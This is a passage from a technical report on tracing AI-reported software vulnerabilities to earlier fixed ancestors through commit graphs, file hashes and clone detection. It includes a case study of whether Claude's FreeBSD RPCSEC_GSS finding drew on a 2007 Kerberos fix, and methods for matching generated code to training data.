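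Suppose an agent examines the fork at f2 and reports the flaw. The auditor goes back from f2 through f1 to c2, the last commit the two projects share, and then forward along the original's branch to c3. If OSV has an entry for the flaw, the entry identifies c3 as the fix. Otherwise the auditor has to read the commits on that branch that changed the flawed file.

The rule makes mistakes when programmers move a fix by hand. If the fork's maintainer had typed the same correction into f3 without merging c3, f3 would have only f2 as a parent, and the rule would label it vulnerable. Git can add "cherry picked from commit" to the message of a commit copied from another branch, but only if the programmer asks for it. A more reliable method compares patch IDs, which are hashes of the changes in a commit. Two commits that make the same change have the same patch ID even if their parents and dates differ.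 The rule can also wrongly label a merge as patched if the programmer discarded the fix while resolving a conflict between the branches.

### How accurate was the fork study?

Lefeuvre and colleagues started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and found 2.2 million forks, across 312 hosting sites, with at least one potentially vulnerable commit that the original repository lacked. The average was 432 forks per original repository but the median was 5, so a few heavily forked projects account for most of the total. In 1.7 million of the forks, at least one branch still ended in an unpatched commit.

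Most forks have no real users, so the researchers checked a sample of the ones that do. They kept forks with more than 100 stars and more than 10 forks of their own, and vulnerabilities with a high severity score. They dropped inactive forks and any fork that no longer had all the files the fix changed. Of the remaining 347 vulnerabilities, they dropped 143 because of poor data, for example where the "fixed" event in OSV pointed to a general release commit instead of the patch. They then used patch IDs to remove forks that had copied the fix by hand, which left 195 pairs of a fork and a vulnerability.

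One of the researchers read the code for each pair. The fix was missing in 135 pairs, and in the other 60 the fork had repaired the flaw in some other way. This gives a precision (the share of reported cases that are correct) of 0.69. Without patch IDs it would have been 0.41. The lower figure is the relevant one for the 1.7 million forks, because the researchers had not yet computed patch IDs for the whole archive. Two forks supplied more than half of the 195 pairs, and leaving them out lowers the precision from 0.69 to 0.60.

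The researchers then wrote to the forks' maintainers and received 13 replies, of which 9 confirmed the vulnerability. That is also 69%, but it applies only to pairs that had already passed the check by hand. If the replies are typical, about 69% of those 135 pairs are real, and the precision over all 195 pairs falls to about 0.48. With only 13 replies, this is a rough guess. The study did not measure recall, the share of all vulnerable forks that the method finds, because nobody has a complete list of them.

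The precision figure matters less for an audit that starts with a working crash demonstration. All 60 errors in the manual check were forks that had already fixed the flaw, and the demonstration rules out this error by showing that the flaw is still there. The auditor's main risks are then picking a fix for a different flaw or missing the right fix.

The study's main example is PANDA, a program analysis tool that began as a fork of the emulator QEMU and has developed separately for over a decade. PANDA still had a vulnerability, CVE-2019-13164, that QEMU had fixed. An agent's report of this flaw would have been useful to PANDA's maintainers, but the fix was already public, and a search of the commit graph leads directly to it.

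### Tracing by identical files

Programmers often download a library and commit its files to their own project. The two projects then share blobs but no commits. *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) describes VDiOS, a tool that uses World of Code to find such copies. It starts from a commit that fixes a flaw and collects the earlier versions of the file, which probably have the flaw, and the later versions, which probably don't. It then finds every project that has ever contained one of the earlier versions and checks the project's current copy of the file. If the file matches an earlier version, the project counts as vulnerable, and if it matches a later version, as fixed. If it matches neither, somebody has edited it and its status is unknown.

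*Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (Reid, Eng and colleagues, 2021) had already tried the method on LZ4, a widely used compression library. The table adds three of the four cases from the VDiOS study. OpenSSL is an encryption library, and libpng reads and writes PNG images.

| Flaw | Vulnerable projects | Fixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ4, CVE-2019-17543 | 36,284 | 12,042 | 7,443 |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2021-3449 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |
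| OpenSSL, "Heartbleed" | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| libpng, CVE-2017-12652 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |

Forks greatly inflate these counts. When Reid and colleagues merged the forks among the 1,614 OpenSSL projects, 132 independent projects remained, and only 23 of those had a commit in the previous six months. Of the 121 projects with Heartbleed, 110 were forks with no activity since before the fix.

The last column shows how many copies exact matching can't classify. The researchers opened ten of the unknown libpng projects and found that eight had fixed the flaw and two had not. The sample is small, but it suggests that an edited file is weak evidence of a repair.

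The vulnerable column may include versions that predate the mistake, because the tool treated all 951 earlier versions of the libpng file as potentially vulnerable. Public records of when a flaw began are often just as unreliable. *V-SZZ* (Bao, 2022) gives the example of a flaw in the video program FFmpeg, whose CVE entry listed versions up to 3.4.1 as affected until a correction three years later changed the limit to 3.2. An auditor should therefore confirm that the older copy has the flaw before treating a later change to it as the fix.

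Reid, Rahkema and Walden repeated the search on a much larger scale. They took 3,615 vulnerabilities whose fix had changed a single file and found that 83.3% of the flawed files had copies in other projects. This time after merging forks, they counted over three million copies in about 719,000 projects. The projects later replaced 3.3% of the copies with a fixed version, changed another 2.3% in some other way, and left the remaining 94.4% unchanged.

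He and colleagues report far more repairs in their study of 17,314 commits that copied a file with a known vulnerability. The exact fixed version later appeared in the receiving project in 47% of cases, and someone edited away the flawed version, for whatever reason, in 84%. The two studies' results probably differ because they counted different things. He and colleagues counted commits, and a single commit can copy many files. Neither result is a safe estimate of how often programmers repair copied code in general.

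The 94.4% figure is encouraging for a backward search, since an unedited file still has the hash of some version in the original project's history. An auditor who looks up that hash will find the original and any fix. But the study could only find copies that matched some version of the original when programmers added them, so it can't show how many others they had edited first.

A hash lookup misses those edited copies, as well as a single function pasted into a larger file. Reid and Mockus, in *Applying the Universal Version History Concept to Help De-Risk Copy-Based Code Reuse*, describe a prototype, UVHistory, that starts from a piece of source code and finds the projects that contain it, as an audit needs to do.

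### Tracing by similar fragments

Once a programmer has edited the copy, an auditor has to compare the code itself. Researchers call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types, which Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025), in *VulCoCo*, define as follows:

- Type 1 clones differ only in spacing and comments.
- Type 2 clones also differ in names, data types or fixed values.
- Type 3 clones also have statements that somebody has added, removed or changed.
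- Type 4 clones do the same job with different code.

A Type 4 match on its own is poor evidence of descent.

Vulnerable clones are harder to find than clones in general, because a flawed function and its corrected version are usually almost identical. The detector VUDDY replaces the names of variables, data types and called functions with standard symbols, then hashes the whole function. A copy with renamed variables still matches, but a copy with one added statement does not. ReDeBug looks for the lines that a fix removed, together with the lines around them. MOVERY reports a match only if the code contains the lines essential to the flaw and lacks the lines from the fix.

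A slice is the set of statements that affect a given variable or depend on it, and slicing is meant to leave out the rest of the function. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (Alomari, Vendome and Gyawali, 2025) presents srcVul, a tool that compares the flawed and fixed versions of a program, picks out the variables in the changed lines and computes a slice for each. It then reduces the slice to four numbers, each divided by the length of the function: the number of variables whose slices it combines, the number of statements in it, the number of other identifiers in it, and the distance between its first and last lines.

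One example comes from a Linux sound driver. The flaw involves a variable named `parent` in a function of 24 lines. The variable's slice has four statements, on lines 697, 714, 716 and 717, and mentions one other identifier. The tool represents the slice as four numbers: 1/24, 4/24, 1/24 and 20/24, or about (0.042, 0.167, 0.042, 0.833). In an older kernel version with a slightly different function, the numbers are (0.045, 0.182, 0.045, 0.818). The tool compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are in exact proportion. Here it is above 0.999, so the tool reports a match.

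Four numbers preserve little of what the code does. A slice with the values (0.05, 0.50, 0.10, 0.80) covers three times as much of its function but would still score 0.93 against the first list and pass the tool's threshold of 0.8. In another example, Alomari and colleagues matched the sound driver to a patch for the kernel's key-management code. Both flaws involve missing or faulty locks, so the patch could give a programmer a useful hint. But nothing suggests that either function descends from the other, and an auditor would be wrong to treat the match as an ancestor.

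In a test by its developers on 1,438 known vulnerabilities in four programs, srcVul found 75% of them with a precision of 91%, while VUDDY found 42% and ReDeBug 38%. The developers counted a match as correct if it corresponded to an entry in the database they had built for srcVul, which may have inflated its results.

Bui and colleagues got a very different result when they tested srcVul on 100 flawed functions with five clones each. srcVul's first suggestion was correct only 22.7% of the time, compared with more than 92% for each of the other tools. Most of the other tools were precise but found few of the clones. A simple hash of the function, with names replaced, gave a correct first suggestion 97.9% of the time, but its first five suggestions included only 23% of the clones, compared with 32% for MOVERY.

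Their own tool, VulCoCo, reached 68%. It first uses a neural network to convert each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for code with a similar purpose. It keeps functions that resemble a known flawed one and discards those closer to the fixed version. A language model then judges whether the remaining functions still have the flaw. The comparison may favour VulCoCo, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote most of the test clones and judged them. VulCoCo still made mistakes when the flawed and fixed versions differed by a line or two.

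The VulCoCo researchers also proposed 400 fixes to 284 real projects. Maintainers accepted 75, and the work led to 15 new CVE entries. One of the clones was in radare2, whose maintainer received 372 AI-generated reports in one e-mail. Somebody had copied a function from the program `file`, renamed it and changed its layout, but it still had a memory flaw reported in `file` as CVE-2015-8865. Exact matching would miss this copy, but a person comparing the two functions can recognise it at once.

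*V1SCAN* (2023) describes a detector that combines version numbers with code comparison to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. On popular programs, running existing tools of both kinds together gave 71% false positives and missed 33% of the vulnerabilities. The new detector reduced these rates to 4% and 7%.

Comparing fragments is much slower than looking up hashes. In 2023, Reid, Rahkema and Walden knew of no tool that could compare single functions or lines across all of World of Code. An auditor has only one function to look up, but somebody would first have to extract and index the functions in billions of files. Fingerprints can make the index smaller. Without an index, the auditor has to narrow the search by hand, for example to projects that do the same job or have a file with the same name.

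### Which copies does each method miss?

| How the code was copied | Commit history | Identical files | Similar fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork that keeps its history | Found | Found if some version of the file is the same | Found |
| Whole file, unchanged, in a new project | Missed | Found | Found |
| File edited before the first commit | Missed | Missed | Usually found if the edits are small |
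| One function pasted into another file | Missed | Missed | Found if the tool compares functions |
| Rewritten with a different structure | Missed | Missed | Often missed |
| Copied from private code | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Exact methods are still the best place to start. A shared commit, unless it is trivial, is almost conclusive evidence of common history. A shared blob is good evidence if the file is long and unusual. A similar function needs more support, such as matching odd variable names, spelling mistakes in comments or unrelated bugs.

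### What do the forward results imply for an audit?

*V0Finder* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is the closest published work to a backward search. It tries to find the origin of vulnerabilities that already have a CVE number. For instance, the entry for CVE-2017-0700 names Android as the affected software, but *V0Finder* traced the flaw to a small program called JPEG-compressor. The tool compares functions, so it can match some edited copies but can't cover as many repositories as a search by hash.

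V0Finder looks for where a flaw began, but an audit must also establish whether anyone had fixed it before the model reported it. V0Finder, VDiOS and the fork study all start from published vulnerabilities, not from bugs reported by AI. They show that orphan vulnerabilities are common, so some AI findings are plausibly among them, but they don't measure what share of AI findings are orphan vulnerabilities.

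The 83.3% figure from Reid, Rahkema and Walden is the share of known, fixed vulnerabilities that had spread to other projects. An auditor needs the reverse, the share of newly reported bugs that have a fixed ancestor. The researchers selected only fixed flaws, whereas a newly reported flaw may not have been fixed anywhere. The auditor's figure also depends on which projects the agents examine. An agent that examines OpenSSL itself is less likely to report an orphan vulnerability than one that examines a small project containing an old copy of OpenSSL.

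Recall matters more in an audit than in a forward search. A forward search that misses half the vulnerable projects still helps the other half. In an audit, each miss makes an old bug look new. Let $p$ be the share of findings that have a fixed ancestor and $r$ the share of those ancestors that the search finds. If the search never reports a false ancestor, the share of apparently new findings that do have one is

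$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

Suppose that 40 of 100 findings have a fixed ancestor. If a search finds half of those ancestors, 80 findings will look new, but 20 of them (25%) won't be. If it finds 90%, 64 will look new, but 4 of them (about 6%) won't be. For a single disputed finding, such as the FreeBSD bug, people can make up for a weak tool by reading the code themselves. They can't do that for thousands of findings, so somebody has to measure $r$, the share of fixed ancestors that the search finds.

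The forward studies have produced much of the material needed to test this kind of tracing. Researchers could take copies whose original and fix are already recorded, give the search only the flawed copy, and count how often it finds the fix. The three million copies found by hash would make this test too easy, because each exactly matches some version of the original. A fair test would need many edited copies like the one in radare2.

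## What does the record show for the FreeBSD bug that Claude reported?

The FreeBSD bug CVE-2026-4747 is a good test of the backward search because the older fix and the dispute about it are public. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a length check was missing from the RPCSEC_GSS code in FreeBSD, a free operating system often used on servers. RPCSEC_GSS is a protocol that lets a client prove its identity to a file server.

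In April, the company Rival Security argued that this bug was CVE-2007-3999, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had fixed in its login system Kerberos in 2007. Giacomo (2026) quotes much of Rival's post in a message to an Italian mailing list. Rival concluded that the finding looked like "combinatorial creativity" and was "a discovery already within its training data". This is a milder claim than flyingpenguin's claim that the model had merely retrieved the answer.

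### The missing check

Each request to the file server carries a signature. To verify it, a function in FreeBSD's kernel (the core of the operating system) rebuilds the request's header in a buffer, a fixed 128-byte block of memory. Eight four-byte fields fill the first 32 bytes. The function then copies in the client's credential, which can be up to 400 bytes long, without checking that it fits in the remaining 96 bytes. If it doesn't fit, it overwrites the memory next to the buffer.

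MIT (2007) describes the same mistake in the corresponding Kerberos function. MIT's fix rejects a request unless

$$32+4\left\lceil \frac{n}{4}\right\rceil\le 128$$

where $n$ is the length of the credential in bytes. The formula rounds $n$ up because the protocol pads data to a multiple of four bytes. The longest credential that passes is 96 bytes.

MIT's first patch, on 4 September 2007, still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, probably because the programmers forgot to count the eight header fields, which take up exactly that much space. MIT corrected the patch the next day. The faulty version has its own CVE entry, which Launchpad lists as *CVE 2007-4743*.

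Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), the report sent to FreeBSD, suggests a different fix, enlarging the buffer to 432 bytes so that even the longest credential fits. According to Rival, the fix FreeBSD adopted is nearly identical to MIT's. The change log, FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss*, is consistent with this. FreeBSD's fix added nine lines and removed one, as did MIT's patch to its own function, though equal line counts don't prove that the lines are the same.

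### Which code did FreeBSD copy?

The FreeBSD file, *svc_rpcsec_gss.c* (Rabson and Song, 2008), begins with copyright notices for the programmers Doug Rabson and Dug Song and for the University of Michigan. The MIT file, *svc_auth_gss.c* (Song, 2000), has the same Michigan and Song notices, from 2000. Both files contain a version stamp from the original project. FreeBSD's stamp has the file's old name, `svc_auth_gss.c`, and is for version 1.27 of 15 January 2002. MIT's is for version 1.28 of 15 October 2002.

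FreeBSD's code therefore comes from an older Michigan version than MIT's code does, and it probably never passed through MIT. The client half of the protocol, in FreeBSD's *Implement support for RPCSEC_GSS authentication to both the NFS client*, is stamped with the same day in January 2002, which suggests that Rabson took both files from one snapshot of the Michigan project.

His commit messages support this. In August 2008, he added the version of the protocol for ordinary programs, and the entry in FreeBSD's history describes the code as "based on an old implementation from the University of Michigan". He added the kernel version three months later (Rabson, 2008, *svn commit*).

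| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Year of the Michigan and Song copyright notices |
| 15 January 2002 | Michigan's version 1.27, which FreeBSD later copied |
| 15 October 2002 | Michigan's version 1.28, which MIT's file comes from |
| 4–5 September 2007 | MIT publishes its fix, then corrects it |
| 6 August 2008 | FreeBSD adds the code for ordinary programs |
| 3 November 2008 | FreeBSD adds the code to its kernel in commit a9148abd9da5 |
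| 19 March 2026 | Anthropic reports the bug to FreeBSD |
| 26 March 2026 | FreeBSD publishes its fix |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic names Claude Mythos Preview as the finder |

FreeBSD imported the flawed code 14 months after MIT had fixed its own copy, which makes this an unusual kind of orphan vulnerability. Kevin Coffman of the University of Michigan, where the code originated, had helped MIT correct its first patch, so someone at Michigan knew about the flaw before Rabson copied the code.

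A search of only the direct ancestors of FreeBSD's file would end at Michigan's version 1.27, which presumably had the flaw because both later branches did. To find the fix, the auditor has to go back to the Michigan code and then forward along MIT's branch.

Rival's post traces the code further back, to the remote procedure call system that Sun Microsystems released in 1985. The surrounding code in FreeBSD comes from Sun's system, but the file with the missing check has Michigan's copyright notice, not Sun's. MIT's advisory and GCVE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) both list Kerberos releases 1.4 through 1.6.2 as affected by the flaw.

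### Which Claude model found the bug?

The FreeBSD (2026) advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" without naming a model, and Anthropic's report doesn't name one either. This led flyingpenguin to suspect that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the bug. But Carlini and colleagues attribute both the discovery and a working attack to Mythos Preview. flyingpenguin later added that Carlini had confirmed this by e-mail, and cited Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview as evidence that staff had access to it from 24 February.

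In a second e-mail, Carlini explained that he had built a harness for finding bugs in Linux and replaced Linux with FreeBSD. flyingpenguin takes this to mean that a person aimed the model at the RPCSEC_GSS code. But in their published account, Carlini and colleagues describe several hours of scanning hundreds of kernel files. If that is right, the model found the function after a person chose the operating system.

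### Which search methods would have found the 2007 fix?

The answers below are predictions from the text of the two files. An auditor would still have to run the searches to confirm them.

| Method | Links FreeBSD's function to MIT's? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared commits | No | Rabson added the code without Michigan's history |
| Identical blobs | No | He edited the file before committing it |
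| Hash of the whole function | No | The functions have different parameters and endings |
| Matching lines around a patch | Probably | The lines around the mistake are the same |
| Copyright notices | Yes | Both files name Michigan and Dug Song |

The two functions differ in many details. FreeBSD's function has a different name, takes different arguments and ends with a special case for a bug in some Linux clients. VUDDY, which hashes whole functions, would therefore miss the match.

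But the part with the mistake is the same. Thirteen consecutive lines in FreeBSD's function, starting with the one that writes the first header field and including the unchecked copy, match MIT's version from before the fix, apart from spacing. Just above them, both functions have a comment about reconstructing the header "for signing (from xdr_callmsg)".

MIT's patch removed only one line from this function, and it put that line back further up. The line and its neighbours are among the 13. ReDeBug searches for the lines that a patch removes and their neighbours, so it would probably report FreeBSD's function as vulnerable, but only if its database included the 2007 patch. MIT published the patch as text in an advisory, so a database built from Git commits could easily lack it.

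The quickest way for an auditor to find MIT's advisory is through the copyright notice at the top of FreeBSD's file. It includes the original file name, `svc_auth_gss.c`, and a web search for that name with "overflow" should lead to the advisory, which names the file and the function. The notice survived because the licence requires anyone who redistributes the source code to keep it. Commit graphs and file hashes would add little here beyond the dates.

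This case is easier than most because Rabson named his source in the commit message, which programmers rarely do. If the code had been copied without a notice or such a message, the 13 matching lines would be the only evidence of copying.

### How much of Rival's argument does the record support?

Rival is right that the two flaws are similar. The notices, version stamps, commit message and matching lines are also good evidence of descent. The evidence still lacks Michigan's version 1.27. If an archive has it, an auditor could check whether it copies the credential without a check. Until then, it remains possible but unlikely that two programmers made the same mistake separately.

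The 2007 fix was probably in Claude's training data, because it is in many public places. MIT put the advisory and the patch on its website. Yu (2007, *updated patch*) sent the corrected advisory to Bugtraq, a security mailing list whose messages other sites republish. Later versions of Kerberos include the repaired function, and FreeBSD's source tree now contains a copy in a directory for MIT's software. A developer who trained a model on public code and web pages would have had to filter very thoroughly to exclude all of this.

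The critics go further than saying exposure was likely, but flyingpenguin offers no document or test to show that the training data contain the 2007 fix. The model might have trained on the repaired function or on the advisory. The advisory would be much more useful for finding the same bug elsewhere because it explains the mistake in plain English, while the repaired function shows a check without explaining why it is there.

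Carlini didn't address the 2007 fix in his e-mails, as flyingpenguin describes them. He replied to a different criticism, that other models could find the bug too, by pointing out that Anthropic had presented the case as an example of writing an attack, not finding a flaw. Anthropic's general argument about zero-days doesn't settle this case, because a description of the same mistake in closely related code had been public for over 18 years.

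Rival and flyingpenguin's argument requires that Claude's finding depended on its training data, and no published experiment has tested this. Even if they are right, the report was useful to FreeBSD, which had shipped the flaw for 17 years. Giacomo similarly argues that a model can resemble a lossy compressed archive of its training data and still be useful.

### The case for recall

The first evidence for recall is that the old advisory closely matches the new bug. It describes a function that copies a credential into a 128-byte buffer, and an earlier step that sets the credential's size limit too high, at 400 bytes. Anthropic's report explains the FreeBSD bug in the same way. This similarity is weak evidence on its own, since any correct report on the same code would mention the same numbers.

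A more specific similarity is in the suggested repair. MIT's patch calculates the space the buffer needs as `8 * BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT + RNDUP(oa->oa_length)`, and Anthropic's report uses `8*BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT + RNDUP(MAX_AUTH_BYTES)`. Both expressions begin with `8 * BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT`, although the FreeBSD function doesn't contain that name and the repair could have used 32 instead.

There are innocent explanations for this. `BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT` is a standard name in this kind of code, and `RNDUP` already occurs in FreeBSD's function. The expression also may not be the model's, because Carlini says in the report that he found the bug with a language model but wrote the e-mail himself.

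The agent might also have copied the expression from the repaired MIT file in FreeBSD's source tree, which would be run-time retrieval even without internet access. Anthropic's report recommends fixing a second copy of the function outside the kernel directory, so either the agent or Carlini had looked at other parts of the tree. Neither the report nor the April post specifies whether the agent's container included the MIT file.

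### The case for a fresh reading

The best argument against recall is that the bug is easy to see once somebody looks at the right function. The buffer's size and the unchecked copy are a few lines apart, and copying network data into a fixed buffer without checking its length is one of the best-known mistakes in C. A model that had learned to recognize such mistakes in general wouldn't need to have seen the 2007 fix to find this bug.

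The security company AISLE tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on the bug, and flyingpenguin reports that all eight detected it. The smallest model mentioned in the post uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. This suggests that the bug doesn't take much skill to spot, but all eight models may have trained on the 2007 advisory too, so the result doesn't prove that they found the bug without relying on memory of the advisory. It also shows little about how hard it is to find this function among hundreds of files.

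The same setup also found bugs in other programs, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video program FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues describe both as subtle interactions between several parts of the code. Running the backward search on these two bugs would show whether they have a fixed ancestor. If they don't, the model can find harder flaws than the one in FreeBSD without an old fix to recall.

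Anthropic's report doesn't mention CVE-2007-3999. Carlini wrote that he felt uneasy because it seemed that somebody would already have caught a 17-year-old bug this simple. He evidently didn't know about the earlier fix, but that is weak evidence about whether the model drew on it, because a model can use something it learned in training without naming the source.

Claude's finding of the FreeBSD bug probably depended little on the 2007 fix in particular, mainly because the mistake is so common and so easy to see. But the evidence is indirect, and all of it is also compatible with a moderate effect.

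### What would settle the question?

Anthropic could easily narrow down the possible explanations by publishing the agent's transcript. If the agent opened MIT's repaired file before reporting the bug, it probably learned of the bug from that file. If it mentioned the Kerberos flaw without reading about it during the task, that would be strong evidence that it recalled the flaw from training. If the transcript showed neither, the source of the finding would remain unclear.

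A decisive experiment would require training the model twice, once on the full training data and once on the same data without any trace of the 2007 fix. That would mean removing the advisory and its copies, both patches, the CVE entries and every repaired version of the file. Both versions of the model would still train on the flawed files, so that they were equally familiar with the rest of the code.

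Researchers would then run each version many times on FreeBSD as it was in early March 2026, with the original harness. Half of the runs would include MIT's repaired file in the container. In the runs without the file, a difference between the two versions would measure dependence on having seen the fix in training. Comparing runs with and without the file would measure the effect of retrieving it at run time.

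Suppose, as in the first section's invented example, that the full model finds the bug in 60% of runs and the other model in 45%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 170 runs of each model, without the repaired file, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also need several models of each kind, because two training runs can give different results by chance.

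This would cost far too much for a model the size of Mythos Preview. AISLE's results suggest that a much smaller model could find the bug if given the right function, which would make the experiment affordable. But the answer might not apply to a larger model, which could work out the problem from the code even if a small model needed the old fix.

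## Can generated code be matched to its sources?

No commit graph links a model-written patch or function to the code the model trained on. An auditor has to search for older code that resembles the output, then judge whether the resemblance is evidence that the output derives from that code.

### Which kinds of copy can point to one source?

The four clone types that researchers use for vulnerable copies also apply to generated code. Suppose the source is this Python function:

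```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s += p
    return s
```

| Clone | Example of a change to the function |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | Add the comment `# sum the prices` |
| Type 2 | Rename `prices` to `weights` |
| Type 3 | Add the line `if p < 0: continue` to the loop |
| Type 4 | Replace the loop with `return sum(prices)` |

Gurioli and colleagues argue that only Type 1 and Type 2 clones can be traced to a single source. A Type 3 or Type 4 clone might be an altered version of one file, but it might also be the model's generalisation from many files, in which case it has no single source.

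Code copied by a person may still be traceable after changes of this kind. FreeBSD's function is a Type 3 clone of MIT's, but the copyright notices in both files show that they have a common origin. Generated code usually has no such notice.

Even an exact match may not identify a source. Thousands of programmers have probably written the function above, and a search would match all of their copies equally well.

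### How Winnowing finds shared passages

Comparing every passage of every file directly would take too long, so many tools compare fingerprints instead. A widely used way to compute them is Winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken described in *Winnowing* in 2003. Its two settings are the length $k$ of the pieces it compares and the size $w$ of a sliding window.

Suppose that a source file contains the C statement `len = len + pad;` and a model writes `len = len + pos;`. With $k=5$ and $w=4$, the method works as follows:

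1. Normalise both texts by removing differences that shouldn't count, such as spaces. This leaves `len=len+pad;` and `len=len+pos;`.
2. Cut each text into k-grams, which are overlapping pieces of $k$ characters. Both texts here have eight.
3. Hash each k-gram.
4. Slide a window along the hashes, $w$ at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. The hashes kept form the fingerprint.
5. Compare the two fingerprints by Jaccard similarity, the number of hashes in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

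With invented hashes, the k-grams might look like this:

| Position | Source | Hash | Model's version | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `len=l` | 62 | `len=l` | 62 |
| 2 | `en=le` | 35 | `en=le` | 35 |
| 3 | `n=len` | 81 | `n=len` | 81 |
| 4 | `=len+` | 47 | `=len+` | 47 |
| 5 | `len+p` | 90 | `len+p` | 90 |
| 6 | `en+pa` | 28 | `en+po` | 66 |
| 7 | `n+pad` | 73 | `n+pos` | 19 |
| 8 | `+pad;` | 54 | `+pos;` | 71 |

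The source's first window holds 62, 35, 81 and 47, so Winnowing keeps 35. The smallest hash in the next window is 35 again, and in the remaining three it is 28. The source's fingerprint is therefore {28, 35}. The same procedure gives {19, 35, 47} for the model's version. The two sets have one hash in common out of four, so

$$J=\frac{|\{35\}|}{|\{19,28,35,47\}|}=\frac{1}{4}$$

Schleimer and colleagues proved that if two texts share a string of at least $w+k-1$ characters, their fingerprints share at least one hash. A string of that length contains $w$ consecutive k-grams, enough to fill a window. Both texts contain that window, and its smallest hash is the same in both. In the example, $w+k-1$ is 8, and the shared string `len=len+p` has nine characters.

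Renaming a variable can make the method miss a match in short passages. If the model had written `size = size + pad;`, the longest string it shared with the source would be `+pad;`, which is too short for the guarantee. The source's fingerprint doesn't include that k-gram's hash, so the similarity would be zero. Replacing variable names with a standard symbol before hashing, as VUDDY does, avoids this. Both statements then become `V=V+V;`, but so does every other statement that assigns the sum of two variables to a variable.

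The guarantee also applies to the repair that Anthropic suggested for the FreeBSD bug. With spaces removed, the repair and MIT's patch share the 27-character string `8*BYTES_PER_XDR_UNIT+RNDUP(`. At these settings their fingerprints must share at least five hashes, so comparing the two texts would certainly reveal the match, though it couldn't show why they match.

A larger window lets Winnowing keep fewer hashes but increases the length of the shortest match it is guaranteed to find. On random text, it keeps about $2/(w+1)$ of the hashes, where $w$ is the window size, which is 40% for a window of 4 and 2% for a window of 100. Schleimer and colleagues tested a window of 100 on 500,000 web pages with 50-character k-grams and kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes. With those settings, the guarantee covers only shared strings of 149 characters or more.

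A larger $k$ screens out idioms, since a phrase shorter than $k$ can't produce a match by itself. Gurioli and colleagues use $k=5$ and $w=4$. With five-character k-grams, even `self.` can produce a match, and it occurs in a huge number of Python files, so they discard any hash that occurs in more than 0.5% of files. Copyright notices and other boilerplate are too long for a larger $k$ to screen out, but MOSS, a plagiarism checker for programming assignments that uses Winnowing, can fingerprint such text in advance and ignore matches to it.

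### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

An auditor who has the model's training data can use a different kind of index to find every exact match in it. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds such an index from a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the text that follows it.

Their example is the string `aabaca`. Its suffixes in alphabetical order are `a`, `aabaca`, `abaca`, `aca`, `baca` and `ca`. The suffix array lists their starting positions, counted from zero, which are 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4. To count how often `a` occurs, a program only needs to find the first and last suffixes that begin with `a`, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. Here they are the first and fourth, so `a` occurs four times.

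The search is fast because each step halves the positions left to check, so about 42 steps narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine took less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase of any length. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the array.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this engine to trace the output of OLMo 2 32B and two related models back to their training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the data consist of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace handles a response in five steps:

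1. Find the longest passages in the response that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those with the least common words. A response of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps 23 passages.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the response.

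The first three steps took 4.5 seconds on average. The tool suits prose better than code because each matched passage must stop at a line break or a full stop. It therefore can't match two consecutive lines of a program as one passage, and a dot in the middle of a function call may also end the match. An auditor who wants to look up a whole function should directly query the underlying index, which has no such rule.

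Short exact matches are weak evidence because independent writing contains so many of them. In *Infini-gram*, Liu and colleagues searched a 360-billion-token collection for phrases from human-written documents, after removing overlapping documents from the collection. At a typical point in a document, the preceding six tokens appeared in the same order somewhere in the collection.

One OLMoTrace demonstration has the same problem. OLMo solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one step of the calculation, showing that $\binom{10}{4}$ is 210, word for word in the training data. The model may have memorized this line, but anyone who calculates the same quantity could write it too. The developers warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

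### A two-stage search

Gurioli and colleagues designed HybridSourceTracker to tolerate renamed variables, as Winnowing does on longer passages, but be fast enough to search billions of files. It first uses a neural network, SourceTracker, to turn a code fragment into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, then searches a database for the 100 files with the closest embeddings. Winnowing then ranks those files by the Jaccard similarity between their fingerprints and the fragment's.

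SourceTracker was trained on pairs, each made up of a 60-token fragment and the file it came from. Training moved the embeddings of a matching pair closer together and pushed those of other files away. In half of the pairs, some variables were renamed. Each word of more than three characters that occurred more than twice in the fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string of digits and letters.

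For the test, they cut fragments from known files, again applied the renaming rule half of the time, and searched a collection of 100,000 files for the source of each fragment. They scored each tool by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all searches. A search scores 1 if the right file comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is missing. The table gives the average as a percentage.

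| Fragment length in tokens | SourceTracker alone | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace, renamed code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
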